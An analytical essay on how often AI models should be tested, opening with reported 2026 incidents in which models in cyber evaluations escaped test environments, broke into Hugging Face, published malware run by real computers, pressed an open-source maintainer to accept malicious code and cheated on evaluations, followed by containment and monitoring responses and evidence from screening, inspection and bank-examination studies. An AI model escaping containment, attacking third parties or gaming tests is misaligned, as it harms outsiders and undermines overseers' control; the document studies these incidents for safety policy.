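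In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, both without their usual safeguards. The models left OpenAI's isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, which, Transformer reports, hosted the answers to the test. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the models, and the attack also affected four accounts at other services. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* reports that Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or datasets.

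OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. In one, real computers downloaded and ran malicious software that a model had published. SC Media reports that two of the organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything until the company told them.

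Nobody at Anthropic had noticed the incidents either. According to the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman who wrote to the company about them, the earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Casar also wrote in his letter that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally only had automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

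The cause was a misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator, which gave the models internet access even though they had been told they had none. OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in a test by Irregular, in which a fictional target shared its name with a real website and the model attacked the real one. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to a single fault in one test scenario, so each further run of that scenario risked another attack on a third party.

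AISI discovered an incident in its own testing on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Agents in a routine cyber evaluation had spent up to three days acting against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one challenge, of which 10 (8.2%) contained 19 unsanctioned actions in total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and pressed the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful messages and files to other people.

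AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no evidence that anyone was harmed. But it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result. It had some warning, because a week earlier it had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The AISI incident is the most relevant of these to how often models should be tested. Anthropic had first released Mythos 5, which took most of the unsanctioned actions, to selected partners about seven weeks earlier. AISI was running it again, along with six other models, to compare a new simulated network with an old one. Testing a model after release can therefore put outsiders at risk too, especially because testing its full ability requires switching off safeguards that normally apply to its users.

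### Why the 8.2% applies only to AISI's runs

The overall rate combines seven models that behaved very differently:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

AISI would have reported a higher figure for the same behaviour if it had run Mythos 5 more often and the other models less. The zero for the other five models isn't very reassuring either, because even if their true rate were 5%, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no such run among 44.

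AISI had also created unusual conditions. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to find out what a capable attacker could do with the models. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live with purpose-built tools. In several runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the task. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went beyond the task even with correct ones.

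The runs were also not independent, so a rate calculated from them can't be treated like the error rate of a machine that starts afresh each time. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

The rate in Anthropic's review was very different, about one incident per 47,000 runs. It can't be applied to other tests either, because it depends on how many of the 141,000 runs used the faulty scenario. A test with clear limits and no internet connection might be much safer than AISI's, and a more capable model might do worse under AISI's conditions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

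### The pauses in testing

AISI stopped all related evaluations on the day it discovered the incident, and paused its highest-risk cyber work. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation activity could resume that week, about nine weeks later. The institute had made three changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC):

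- It tightened its controls on internet access, which testers now have to justify for each evaluation.
- It introduced monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task while a test is running.
- It reassessed how it designs evaluations, so that they assume a capable model may exceed its task, and added checks that each challenge has a permitted solution.

AISI called this the first phase of the work, so some of the riskiest tests may have stayed on hold for longer.

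Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks" and internal ones more briefly, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It also built a classifier that blocks agents' attempts to break out of a test and alerts a person. Outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now follow rules similar to AISI's. Their tests have no internet access by default, and the organisations must check this before every evaluation.

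It is hard to tell exactly what went untested. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. On 28 September, it published a study of whether Astra would carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on. The study used simulations, so AISI could examine some of the behaviour it had seen in July without exposing anyone to it.

AISI missed testing other models for an unrelated reason. Anthropic gave no organisation outside the US access to Mythos 5.1, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold the models they launched on 22 September until US authorities had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In October a British minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test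 latest AI models, minister says*).

Anthropic's pause in outside cyber tests may have left a clearer gap. The company announced on 31 August that the tests had resumed and launched Mythos 5.1 the next day, so outsiders probably couldn't test that model's hacking ability for much of August.

A pause also cancels more tests for a tester who runs them often. Nine weeks without testing would cancel about two rounds of monthly tests, but would have only about a one in three chance of cancelling a test on a six-monthly schedule. If more tests make an incident more likely, the pauses that follow will offset some of the time that frequent testing saves.

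### Better containment or fewer tests

Most of these incidents had causes that testers could fix without testing less. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in other evaluations. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When it reviewed recent internal evaluations that ran inside its own isolation tools, it found several misconfigurations but no case where a model had broken through to outside systems.

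Some invented numbers show how much containment could matter. Suppose each round of tests has a 1% chance of harming somebody outside the test. The chance of at least one incident a year would then be 11% with monthly testing and 2% with testing every six months. If better containment cut the chance to 0.1% per round, monthly testing would carry a yearly risk of 1.2%, which is lower than the risk of six-monthly testing without the improvement. The cost of a test in the formula for the best interval also includes expected damage, so safer tests justify shorter intervals.

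The break-in at Hugging Face is the hardest case for this reply. OpenAI had meant to seal the test environment, but its models got out through a flaw nobody knew about. Chan told Axios that testing earlier and isolating models better would both help, but he thinks people will struggle to contain anything much more intelligent than they are. If he is right, the chance of an escape could rise with each new model even as testers improve their precautions.

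Ordinary mistakes will also continue. From April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but still overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The mistake didn't expose anyone outside the test, but it occurred even though AISI had spent part of five months securing that network. Testers therefore need several layers of protection, including one that works while the test is running. The NCSC likewise warned after the incidents that detecting them later would not be enough.

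Containment also takes time, which will be hardest on the testers who have the least of it. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to have the model try to escape from the test environment, under close supervision and ideally at length, before the real evaluation begins. A team with four working days can hardly fit that in. Some will also be tempted to save money in riskier ways. When Canal explained what unpublished flaws would cost, one leading AI company suggested that its model could look for new ones on the open internet.

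A closed environment can also hide what a model can do, since a real attacker has internet access. Simulations partly solve this problem. Anthropic has tested models by having a second model imitate the systems they tried to attack, which lets testers see how far a model would go without giving it a real target. The results depend on how accurate the imitation is, but they may be enough for a regular check.

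Supporters of testing can fairly point out that the incidents revealed misbehaviour more serious than Anthropic's pre-release audits had warned of. Anthropic admits this and has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a hacking task with no permitted solution. That is a good reason to run such tests in isolation, but it doesn't justify harming an open-source maintainer who never agreed to take part.

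Better containment is therefore the stronger remedy, as long as it comes before any increase in testing. Testers could run most of their regular checks in closed or simulated environments and reserve live internet access for the few evaluations that need it. They would also need good records, and SC Media's commentary proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt" of what ran and in which configuration. If a tester discovered a fault after a year of monthly tests, they could use the receipts to find which of the twelve rounds it had affected and whom to warn.

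## What other fields found when they tested more often

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing outcomes for released AI models tested at different frequencies. Researchers have made such comparisons for breast screening, restaurant inspections and bank examinations, and nuclear regulators learned from experience how frequent testing affects backup generators. Only the main bank study found a clear improvement from shortening the interval.

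### Breast screening

The UK Breast Screening Frequency Trial randomly assigned nearly 100,000 women to have a mammogram every year or every three years after their 50th birthday, according to ecancer's *3 yearly screening intervals best*. Women in the yearly group had a 7% lower risk of dying from breast cancer, but the 95% interval ran from 37% lower to 37% higher. Yearly screening therefore showed no clear benefit over screening every three years, though the trial couldn't rule out a worthwhile one.

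The true benefit may be too small for a trial to detect. *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening*, a review for the European Commission, cites a study that used six computer models. For one age group, the models' median estimate was that yearly screening would prevent 30 more deaths per 100,000 women than screening every two years. In a group half the size of the UK trial, that would be about 15 deaths. The same study predicted more overdiagnosis with yearly screening, and another model estimated that radiation from the extra mammograms would cause two deaths per 100,000 women.

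The increase in false alarms from more frequent testing is much easier to see. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) uses records of nearly 3 million mammograms from 903,495 American women. It estimates that a woman who has a digital mammogram every year for ten years has a 56.3% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 38.1% if she has one every two years. The average woman in the study had only 3.3 mammograms, so these ten-year figures come from a statistical model.

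The formula that gave the false-alarm rate for a safe chatbot also fits mammography. A single digital mammogram gave a false alarm 8.2% of the time in women screened yearly, so ten independent tests would give a 57.5% chance of at least one false alarm. The rate was 9.5% in women screened every two years, so five independent tests would give a 39.3% chance. Both results are close to Ho and colleagues' estimates, so false alarms in mammography accumulate almost as if they were independent. False alarms from AI tests may be less independent.

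Ho and colleagues also found that using a newer three-dimensional scan cut the ten-year chance of a false alarm from yearly screening by 6.7 percentage points, while switching from yearly digital mammograms to one every two years cut it by 18.2 points. Some false alarms lead doctors to recommend a needless biopsy. In one study in the European review, the chance of this was 11.4% for white women screened yearly, 5.9% for those screened every two years and 3.9% for those screened every three.

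Less frequent tests can be enough even for people at higher risk. *Annual versus less frequent mammographic surveillance in people* describes Mammo-50, a trial in which Donnelly, Elbeltagi and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 women to yearly or less frequent mammograms. The women were 50 or older and had had surgery for breast cancer. Hospital Healthcare's *Less frequent mammography suggested for over 50s post breast cancer diagnosis* reports that less frequent screening was "non-inferior" for survival and recurrence, meaning that any loss was probably smaller than a margin the researchers had set in advance.

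Another approach is to vary the interval with each person's risk. The WISDOM trial in the United States randomly assigned 14,212 women to screening based on their genes and other risk factors, and 14,160 to yearly mammograms. Women at the highest risk alternated between a mammogram and an MRI scan every six months, according to NEJM Clinician. HealthDay's *SABCS Risk Based Screening Noninferior for Identifying Stage IIB Breast Cancer* (2025) reports that the risk-based group had fewer mammograms and did no worse on advanced cancers (stage IIB or above). They had just as many biopsies, though, so testing less often doesn't always reduce follow-up procedures.

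Fernandez (2025), in *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer*, an announcement from the university that coordinated the WISDOM trial, makes the stronger claim that the individualised approach can lower the chance of more advanced cancers. The trial's finding of non-inferiority doesn't establish that. The trial also changed several things at once, including the type of scan, so it can't show the effect of the screening interval alone. It does support testing those at highest risk most often, which for AI would mean testing a capable public model more often than a weak one.

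### How early detection can look better than it is

Finding a cancer earlier makes survival after diagnosis longer even when it doesn't delay death, an effect called lead-time bias. Suppose a woman will die of breast cancer at 70 whatever her doctors do. Her survival after diagnosis will be three years if she finds a lump at 67, or six if a mammogram finds the cancer at 64. Screening trials avoid this bias by counting deaths from the date of random assignment.

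A study of AI testing could make the same mistake. Suppose a chatbot crosses a hacking threshold on 15 January and a criminal uses it in an attack on 1 October. With monthly tests the company learns of the danger on 1 February, and with six-monthly tests on 1 July. If the company doesn't fix the problem in either case, the attack still happens on 1 October, but the time from the positive test to the attack is eight months with monthly tests and three with six-monthly ones. The study should start counting from a date that testing can't change, such as the model's release or the day somebody published the tool that made it dangerous.

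Length bias arises because periodic tests are more likely to find slow-growing cases. A slow-growing tumour may be visible on a scan for years before it causes symptoms, while a fast-growing one may appear and cause symptoms between two scans. The tumours screening finds are therefore milder on average than those women find themselves, so comparing patients whose cancer was found by screening with other patients makes screening look more effective than it is. In a report on a separate screening study, ecancer quotes a researcher who says that many tumours found in women over 75 are slow-growing and may never cause a problem.

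Some dangerous AI abilities also take longer than others to lead to harm. Suppose criminals take a year to exploit each of 100 abilities, but only a month to exploit each of another 100. A perfect test every six months would find all of the slow ones before criminals exploited them, but only about 17 of the fast ones. About 85% of the abilities found in time would be slow ones, which give a company plenty of time to act. The company's record of preventing harm after a positive test could look excellent even though criminals had already exploited most of the fast ones.

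This example also shows an advantage of testing more often. A perfect monthly test would find all 100 fast dangers before misuse, about two weeks ahead on average. A company would prevent many of those attacks if it could build a safeguard in a week, but none if it needed three months.

### Restaurant inspections

Restaurant inspection resembles AI testing more than medical screening does in one respect, because the person who finds the problem has to get somebody else to fix it. In *Restaurant Inspection Frequency and Food Safety Compliance*, Newbold, McKeary and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned high-risk food premises in Hamilton, Ontario, to three, four or five routine inspections during 2006. Premises with three inspections had 0.16 critical infractions (such as food kept at unsafe temperatures) per visit, compared with 0.19 for those with four and 0.21 for those with five. These differences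 weren't statistically significant, and they were in the opposite direction from what we'd expect if extra visits helped.

Most owners didn't notice the extra visits. Before the trial, 76% of the inspectors who answered a survey thought more routine inspections would reduce the need for follow-up visits, but only 37% thought so afterwards. One inspector wrote that operators cited more than once for critical infractions "were not overly concerned about achieving greater compliance".

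A serious weakness of the trial is that Newbold and colleagues moved any place that missed its target number of inspections into a lower-frequency group. The city planned to inspect 110 places four times and another 110 five times, but closures, missed visits and other problems reduced those groups to 76 and 56. If inspectors were more likely to miss visits to certain kinds of restaurant, the groups were no longer comparable. A trial of AI testing should therefore compare models by their randomly assigned testing interval, even if testers miss some dates.

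A later trial in Saskatoon found no benefit either. Medu, Turner and colleagues (*Restaurant inspection frequency*, 2016) randomly assigned 73 restaurants with a history of poor inspections to two routine visits a year and 78 to one. Critical hazards fell by 61% during the trial, but they fell in both groups, and the difference between the groups wasn't significant.

Without the second group, the city could easily have credited the extra inspections with the 61% fall. Part of the fall may have been regression to the mean. If researchers pick restaurants because they did badly in the past, some will have had a run of bad luck and will do better next time anyway. Similarly, if testers retest only the AI models that did worst on a safeguard test, the models' average score will probably improve even if nobody fixes anything.

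Some evidence suggests that long gaps between inspections do matter. *The effects of inspection frequency and food handler education on restaurant inspection* (1995) examined 30 randomly selected Canadian restaurants. Violations were worse when more than 12 months had passed since the last inspection, but not after shorter gaps. The study was small and didn't assign the intervals at random, so other differences between the restaurants could explain the result.

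Hamilton's own records show a similar pattern. Between 2001 and 2003, the share of required inspections the city completed rose from 71% to 85%, and the share of inspections that needed no follow-up rose from 43% to 77%. By 2005 the city was completing 95% of required inspections, but the share needing no follow-up had stayed at about 75%. Other changes could have contributed to the early improvement, but the records are consistent with the idea that a basic schedule helps and further visits add little.

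These studies measured hazards and infractions, which may be a poor guide to how many people get sick. None of them counted cases of food poisoning.

### Bank examinations

Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used a size cut-off in American banking law to study the effects of examination frequency without running a trial. Regulators must examine every bank at least once every 12 months, but a small, healthy bank can qualify for an 18-month limit. "Small" meant having less than $250 million in assets for most of the period they studied, and less than $500 million after the law changed in 2006. Banks just above and just below the cut-off are otherwise much alike, so comparing them (a regression discontinuity design) is almost as good as assigning the intervals at random.

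Crossing the cut-off shortened the gap between examinations by 98 days on average. Rezende and Wu estimate that bringing examinations 100 days closer together had these effects:

| Measure | Typical level | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in or near default, as a share of all loans | About 1% | Down 0.64 percentage points |
| Loans written off, as a share of all loans | About 0.4% | Down 0.09 percentage points |
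| Return on equity | About 12% | Up 1.68 percentage points |

The banks in the study had good ratings and enough capital, so the extra examinations seem to have helped banks that already looked safe. That is relevant to a model that has scored just below a capability threshold.

Rezende and Wu would have missed the effect without the cut-off. When they simply compared banks examined more and less often, they found almost no relationship between examination frequency and performance. Regulators examine troubled banks more often, which hides any benefit of the examinations. AI testers probably also spend more time on the models that worry them most, so a study of their existing records could make frequent testing look useless, or even harmful, when it was helping.

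The result warrants caution. A cut of 0.64 percentage points from a typical level of 1% is surprisingly large, and the banks reported the loan figures themselves. Rezende and Wu work for the Federal Reserve Board, which oversees some of the examinations. Emmons (2012), in *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"*, adds that the study covers small American banks and can't be generalised to large ones.

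A separate study, *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found that banks receiving more supervisory attention held safer loans, without lower growth or profits. The study measured how much attention banks received, not how often they were examined, but its findings make it more believable that closer supervision reduces risk.

Bank examiners have much more influence than most AI testers. They meet a bank's senior managers, explain how to fix the problems they found and rate the bank from 1 to 5. If the bank doesn't improve, regulators can take formal action against it or its staff. A bank with a poor rating also no longer qualifies for the 18-month interval between examinations. AI regulators could use a similar rule, allowing longer gaps between tests for companies that fix problems promptly.

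### Backup generators at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have diesel generators that must start quickly if the plant loses outside power. Plants used to test them by starting the engines cold, bringing them to full speed within 10 to 12 seconds and to full load within 45 seconds. In July 1984 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plants that these tests were damaging the engines and asked them to do fewer cold, fast starts (*Proposed Staff Actions to Improve and Maintain Diesel Generator Reliability*).

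Engines then failed at three sites within a few months, long before the end of their normal lives. Operators had started one of them about 100 times without first pumping oil through it by hand. The NRC's *Recent Engine Failures of Emergency Diesel Generators* (1985) says that investigators had not determined the exact causes, but that the testing requirements may have made existing problems worse.

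Later research suggested that the main problem was how plants ran the tests rather than how often. *Results of Diesel Generator Aging Study* (Beckjord, 1989) reports that fast starts aged the engines substantially, while a well-managed monthly test had little effect. It recommended bringing an engine to full speed over about 30 seconds and adding the load gradually, so that plants could keep testing every month without wearing out the generators. Better containment could similarly make it safer to test AI models often for hacking abilities.

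The study also recommended getting more information from each test. If a generator's reliability fell from 98% to 92%, a plant that recorded only whether the engine started might take a year or more to notice, and would have only a 60% chance of doing so. Beckjord therefore recommended that plants track about 50 measurements each month and look for signs of wear before the engine failed. AI testers can similarly record how many steps of a simulated attack a model completes, as AISI does, so they can see it improving before it first completes the whole attack.

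For years, many plants also had to test a generator more often after it had failed several times. The NRC's *Removal of Accelerated Testing and Special Reporting Requirements for Emergency Diesel Generators* (1994) let them drop this rule if they committed to a maintenance programme that found and corrected the cause of each failure. They still had to run the regular test every 31 days. An AI company that gets a worrying result could likewise put its extra effort into finding and fixing the cause, then test again to check the fix.

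### When a shorter interval helped

These cases suggest that frequent testing helps only when an effective remedy exists, the tester can get somebody to use it, and the test itself does little damage. The bank examinations met all three conditions. Banks can hold safer loans, examiners can press them to do so, and an examination doesn't make a bank less sound. The generator tests did too much damage until engineers changed how they started the engines.

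Meeting those conditions doesn't guarantee a benefit, however. Doctors can treat many breast cancers, patients usually want treatment, and the radiation from a mammogram does little harm, yet the UK trial found no clear gain from yearly screening. Restaurant inspectors could order follow-up visits, but more frequent routine inspections made no measurable difference in two cities. Tests on the existing schedule may already have found most of the problems that testing could help solve.

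To improve outcomes, an extra test also has to find a problem that would have got worse before the next scheduled test. This may be why restaurants did no better with five inspections a year than with three, although going more than a year without an inspection seemed to matter. There are too few studies to be sure, and the fields differ in many other ways. But the studies give a reason to expect that the first scheduled retest of a model nobody would otherwise retest would help more than moving from monthly to weekly tests.

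### Why AI is harder to study

Ho and colleagues had records from more than 900,000 women, whereas Gray Swan's public tracker had reports on 78 AI models in early December 2026. Companies have also stopped selling some of the models they have released. With so few models, even a large difference in outcomes between two testing schedules would be hard to detect.

Models are also less independent of each other than patients are. A radiologist who misreads one woman's scan usually won't misread the next woman's for the same reason. But two models from the same company may share training data, safeguards and tools, and testers may examine both with the same faulty software, so a study could count one repeated error as several separate ones.

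Banks lose money on loans every year, so researchers can measure changes in those losses. But the worst harms that AI tests aim to prevent are rare and may never have happened. If 39 models went a year without causing a catastrophe, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about 7% per model per year. It would provide almost no evidence about whether the testing schedule had worked.

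Unlike tumours, attackers can respond to the tests. Suppose a trial tests half of the chatbots every month and the other half every six months. If criminals notice that their tricks stop working sooner on the chatbots tested monthly, they could move to the others. The monthly group would then have fewer attacks and the six-monthly group more, so monthly testing would appear to have a large benefit even if the total number of attacks stayed the same. Researchers would need to measure the total as well as the difference between the groups.

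### A trial of testing intervals

These problems make a trial difficult, but companies and testers could still run a useful one. Each unit would be a released model paired with one risk area, such as a particular chatbot's ability to help with biological weapons. The trial could work as follows:

1. Researchers publish the outcomes they will measure and how they will analyse them.
2. They assign each pair at random to monthly or six-monthly tests. Both groups also get a test after every update by the developer, so the trial measures what the calendar adds.
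3. Testers report any severe danger to the company immediately, whichever group the pair is in.
4. Other testers check whether the company's fixes work, without knowing which schedule each pair was on.
5. At the end, testers run saved copies of every model with all the tools that outsiders published during the trial. This shows when each model crossed a threshold, including crossings that neither schedule caught.

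The last step requires companies to keep old checkpoints and let testers run them without safeguards. It prevents lead-time bias because researchers can measure delay from the crossing rather than from the positive test. It also reduces length bias by adding dangers that the scheduled tests missed.

Assigning pairs means one chatbot could be tested monthly for biology and every six months for chemistry. A careful company would then probably have pairs in both groups, which makes the comparison fairer. But fixes may carry over between groups. If a monthly biology test leads the company to improve a filter that also blocks requests about chemical weapons, the six-monthly group benefits too, and the trial underestimates the effect of monthly testing. Assigning whole models would avoid this but leave fewer units to compare.

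Researchers should also record the tests' downsides, including staff time, needless restrictions on users and any harm to outsiders. A trial that counted only the dangers found would have made fast-start tests of diesel engines look successful until the engines failed.

Companies would have to volunteer, and those that did might respond to findings better than others. Researchers might also learn something from the testing pauses of 2026 or from rules that require reports every six months, although the testing intervals are not randomly assigned in either case.

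### How many models the trial would need

Suppose that 10% of models tested every six months contribute to a serious incident each year, and that monthly testing cuts this to 5%. Call these rates p₁ and p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual two-sided 5% level, each group needs about this many model-years:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The calculation then has three steps:

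1. The terms in square brackets are 0.09 and 0.0475, which add up to 0.1375.
2. The difference between the rates is 0.05, and its square is 0.0025. Dividing 0.1375 by 0.0025 gives 55.
3. Multiplying 55 by 2.8², or 7.84, gives about 430 model-years per group.

If the trial included all 78 models in Gray Swan's tracker, each group would have 39 and the trial would take about 11 years. Few of those models would still be on sale by then. If serious incidents were ten times rarer, and the trial had to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% a year, each group would need about 4,700 model-years, which would take around 120 years.

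Splitting the models into risk areas doesn't solve this, because it adds units to the trial without adding incidents. Gray Swan lists four catastrophic risk areas: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Pairing each area with 78 models gives 312 pairs, or 156 per group. But if the 10% risk is spread evenly over the four areas, each pair's risk is 2.5%. Detecting a fall to 1.25% would take about 1,840 pair-years per group, or almost 12 years.

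### Outcomes that arrive sooner

A shorter trial could measure the time between a model crossing a threshold and a verified fix, meaning a safeguard that an independent tester has confirmed works. In the earlier chatbot example, this time averaged 7.5 months with tests every six months and 3.75 months with monthly tests, assuming that confirming the fix takes no extra time. If the times have a standard deviation of 4 months, each group would need about 2 × 7.84 × (4/3.75)², or 18, crossings.

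If 12% of pairs cross a threshold each year, as in the same example, 156 pairs will produce about 19 crossings a year. One year could therefore produce enough crossings, though researchers would have to wait longer to see when the fixes arrived. The table compares this outcome with serious incidents, assuming all 78 models take part.

| Outcome | Six-monthly tests | Monthly tests | Needed in each group | Time to collect |
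|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a serious incident | 10% a year | 5% a year | 430 model-years | 11 years |
| Models with a serious incident | 1% a year | 0.5% a year | 4,700 model-years | 120 years |
| Time to a verified fix | 7.5 months | 3.75 months | 18 crossings | About 1 year, plus follow-up |
| Time to a verified fix | 7.5 months | 6.5 months | 251 crossings | 13 years, plus follow-up |

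If fixes usually wait for a scheduled release, as in the last row, monthly testing saves only one month, and the trial again becomes too long to be practical. The trial would also need more crossings if one published tool took several models over a threshold at once, because those crossings wouldn't be independent. Researchers would have to include crossings that a company never fixed, because leaving them out would make a schedule that missed difficult problems look faster.

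A study could also use how often people get past a model's safeguards as its outcome, which would produce plenty of data quickly. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran over 12 days in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times. Millions of attempts can measure each model's safeguards precisely, but they can't make up for the small number of models. A study that split 26 models evenly between two testing schedules would have only 13 on each.

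Medical researchers also use outcomes they can measure before deaths occur. In the UK screening trial, they first predicted deaths from the characteristics of the women's tumours, then counted the actual deaths years later. They found no significant difference between yearly and three-yearly screening with either method. They could predict deaths because doctors had long records linking tumours to deaths. AI researchers have no similar record linking the speed of a fix to the harm it prevents.

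A verified fix may prevent no harm. If nobody was going to misuse the ability, a trial that counts fixes would record a case of overdiagnosis as a success. Criminals may also switch to an open-weight model on the day the fix arrives. And companies may fix problems faster because they know researchers are timing them. Even if a trial showed that monthly testing halves the time to a verified fix, researchers would still need data on attacks across all available models to know whether fewer people had been harmed.
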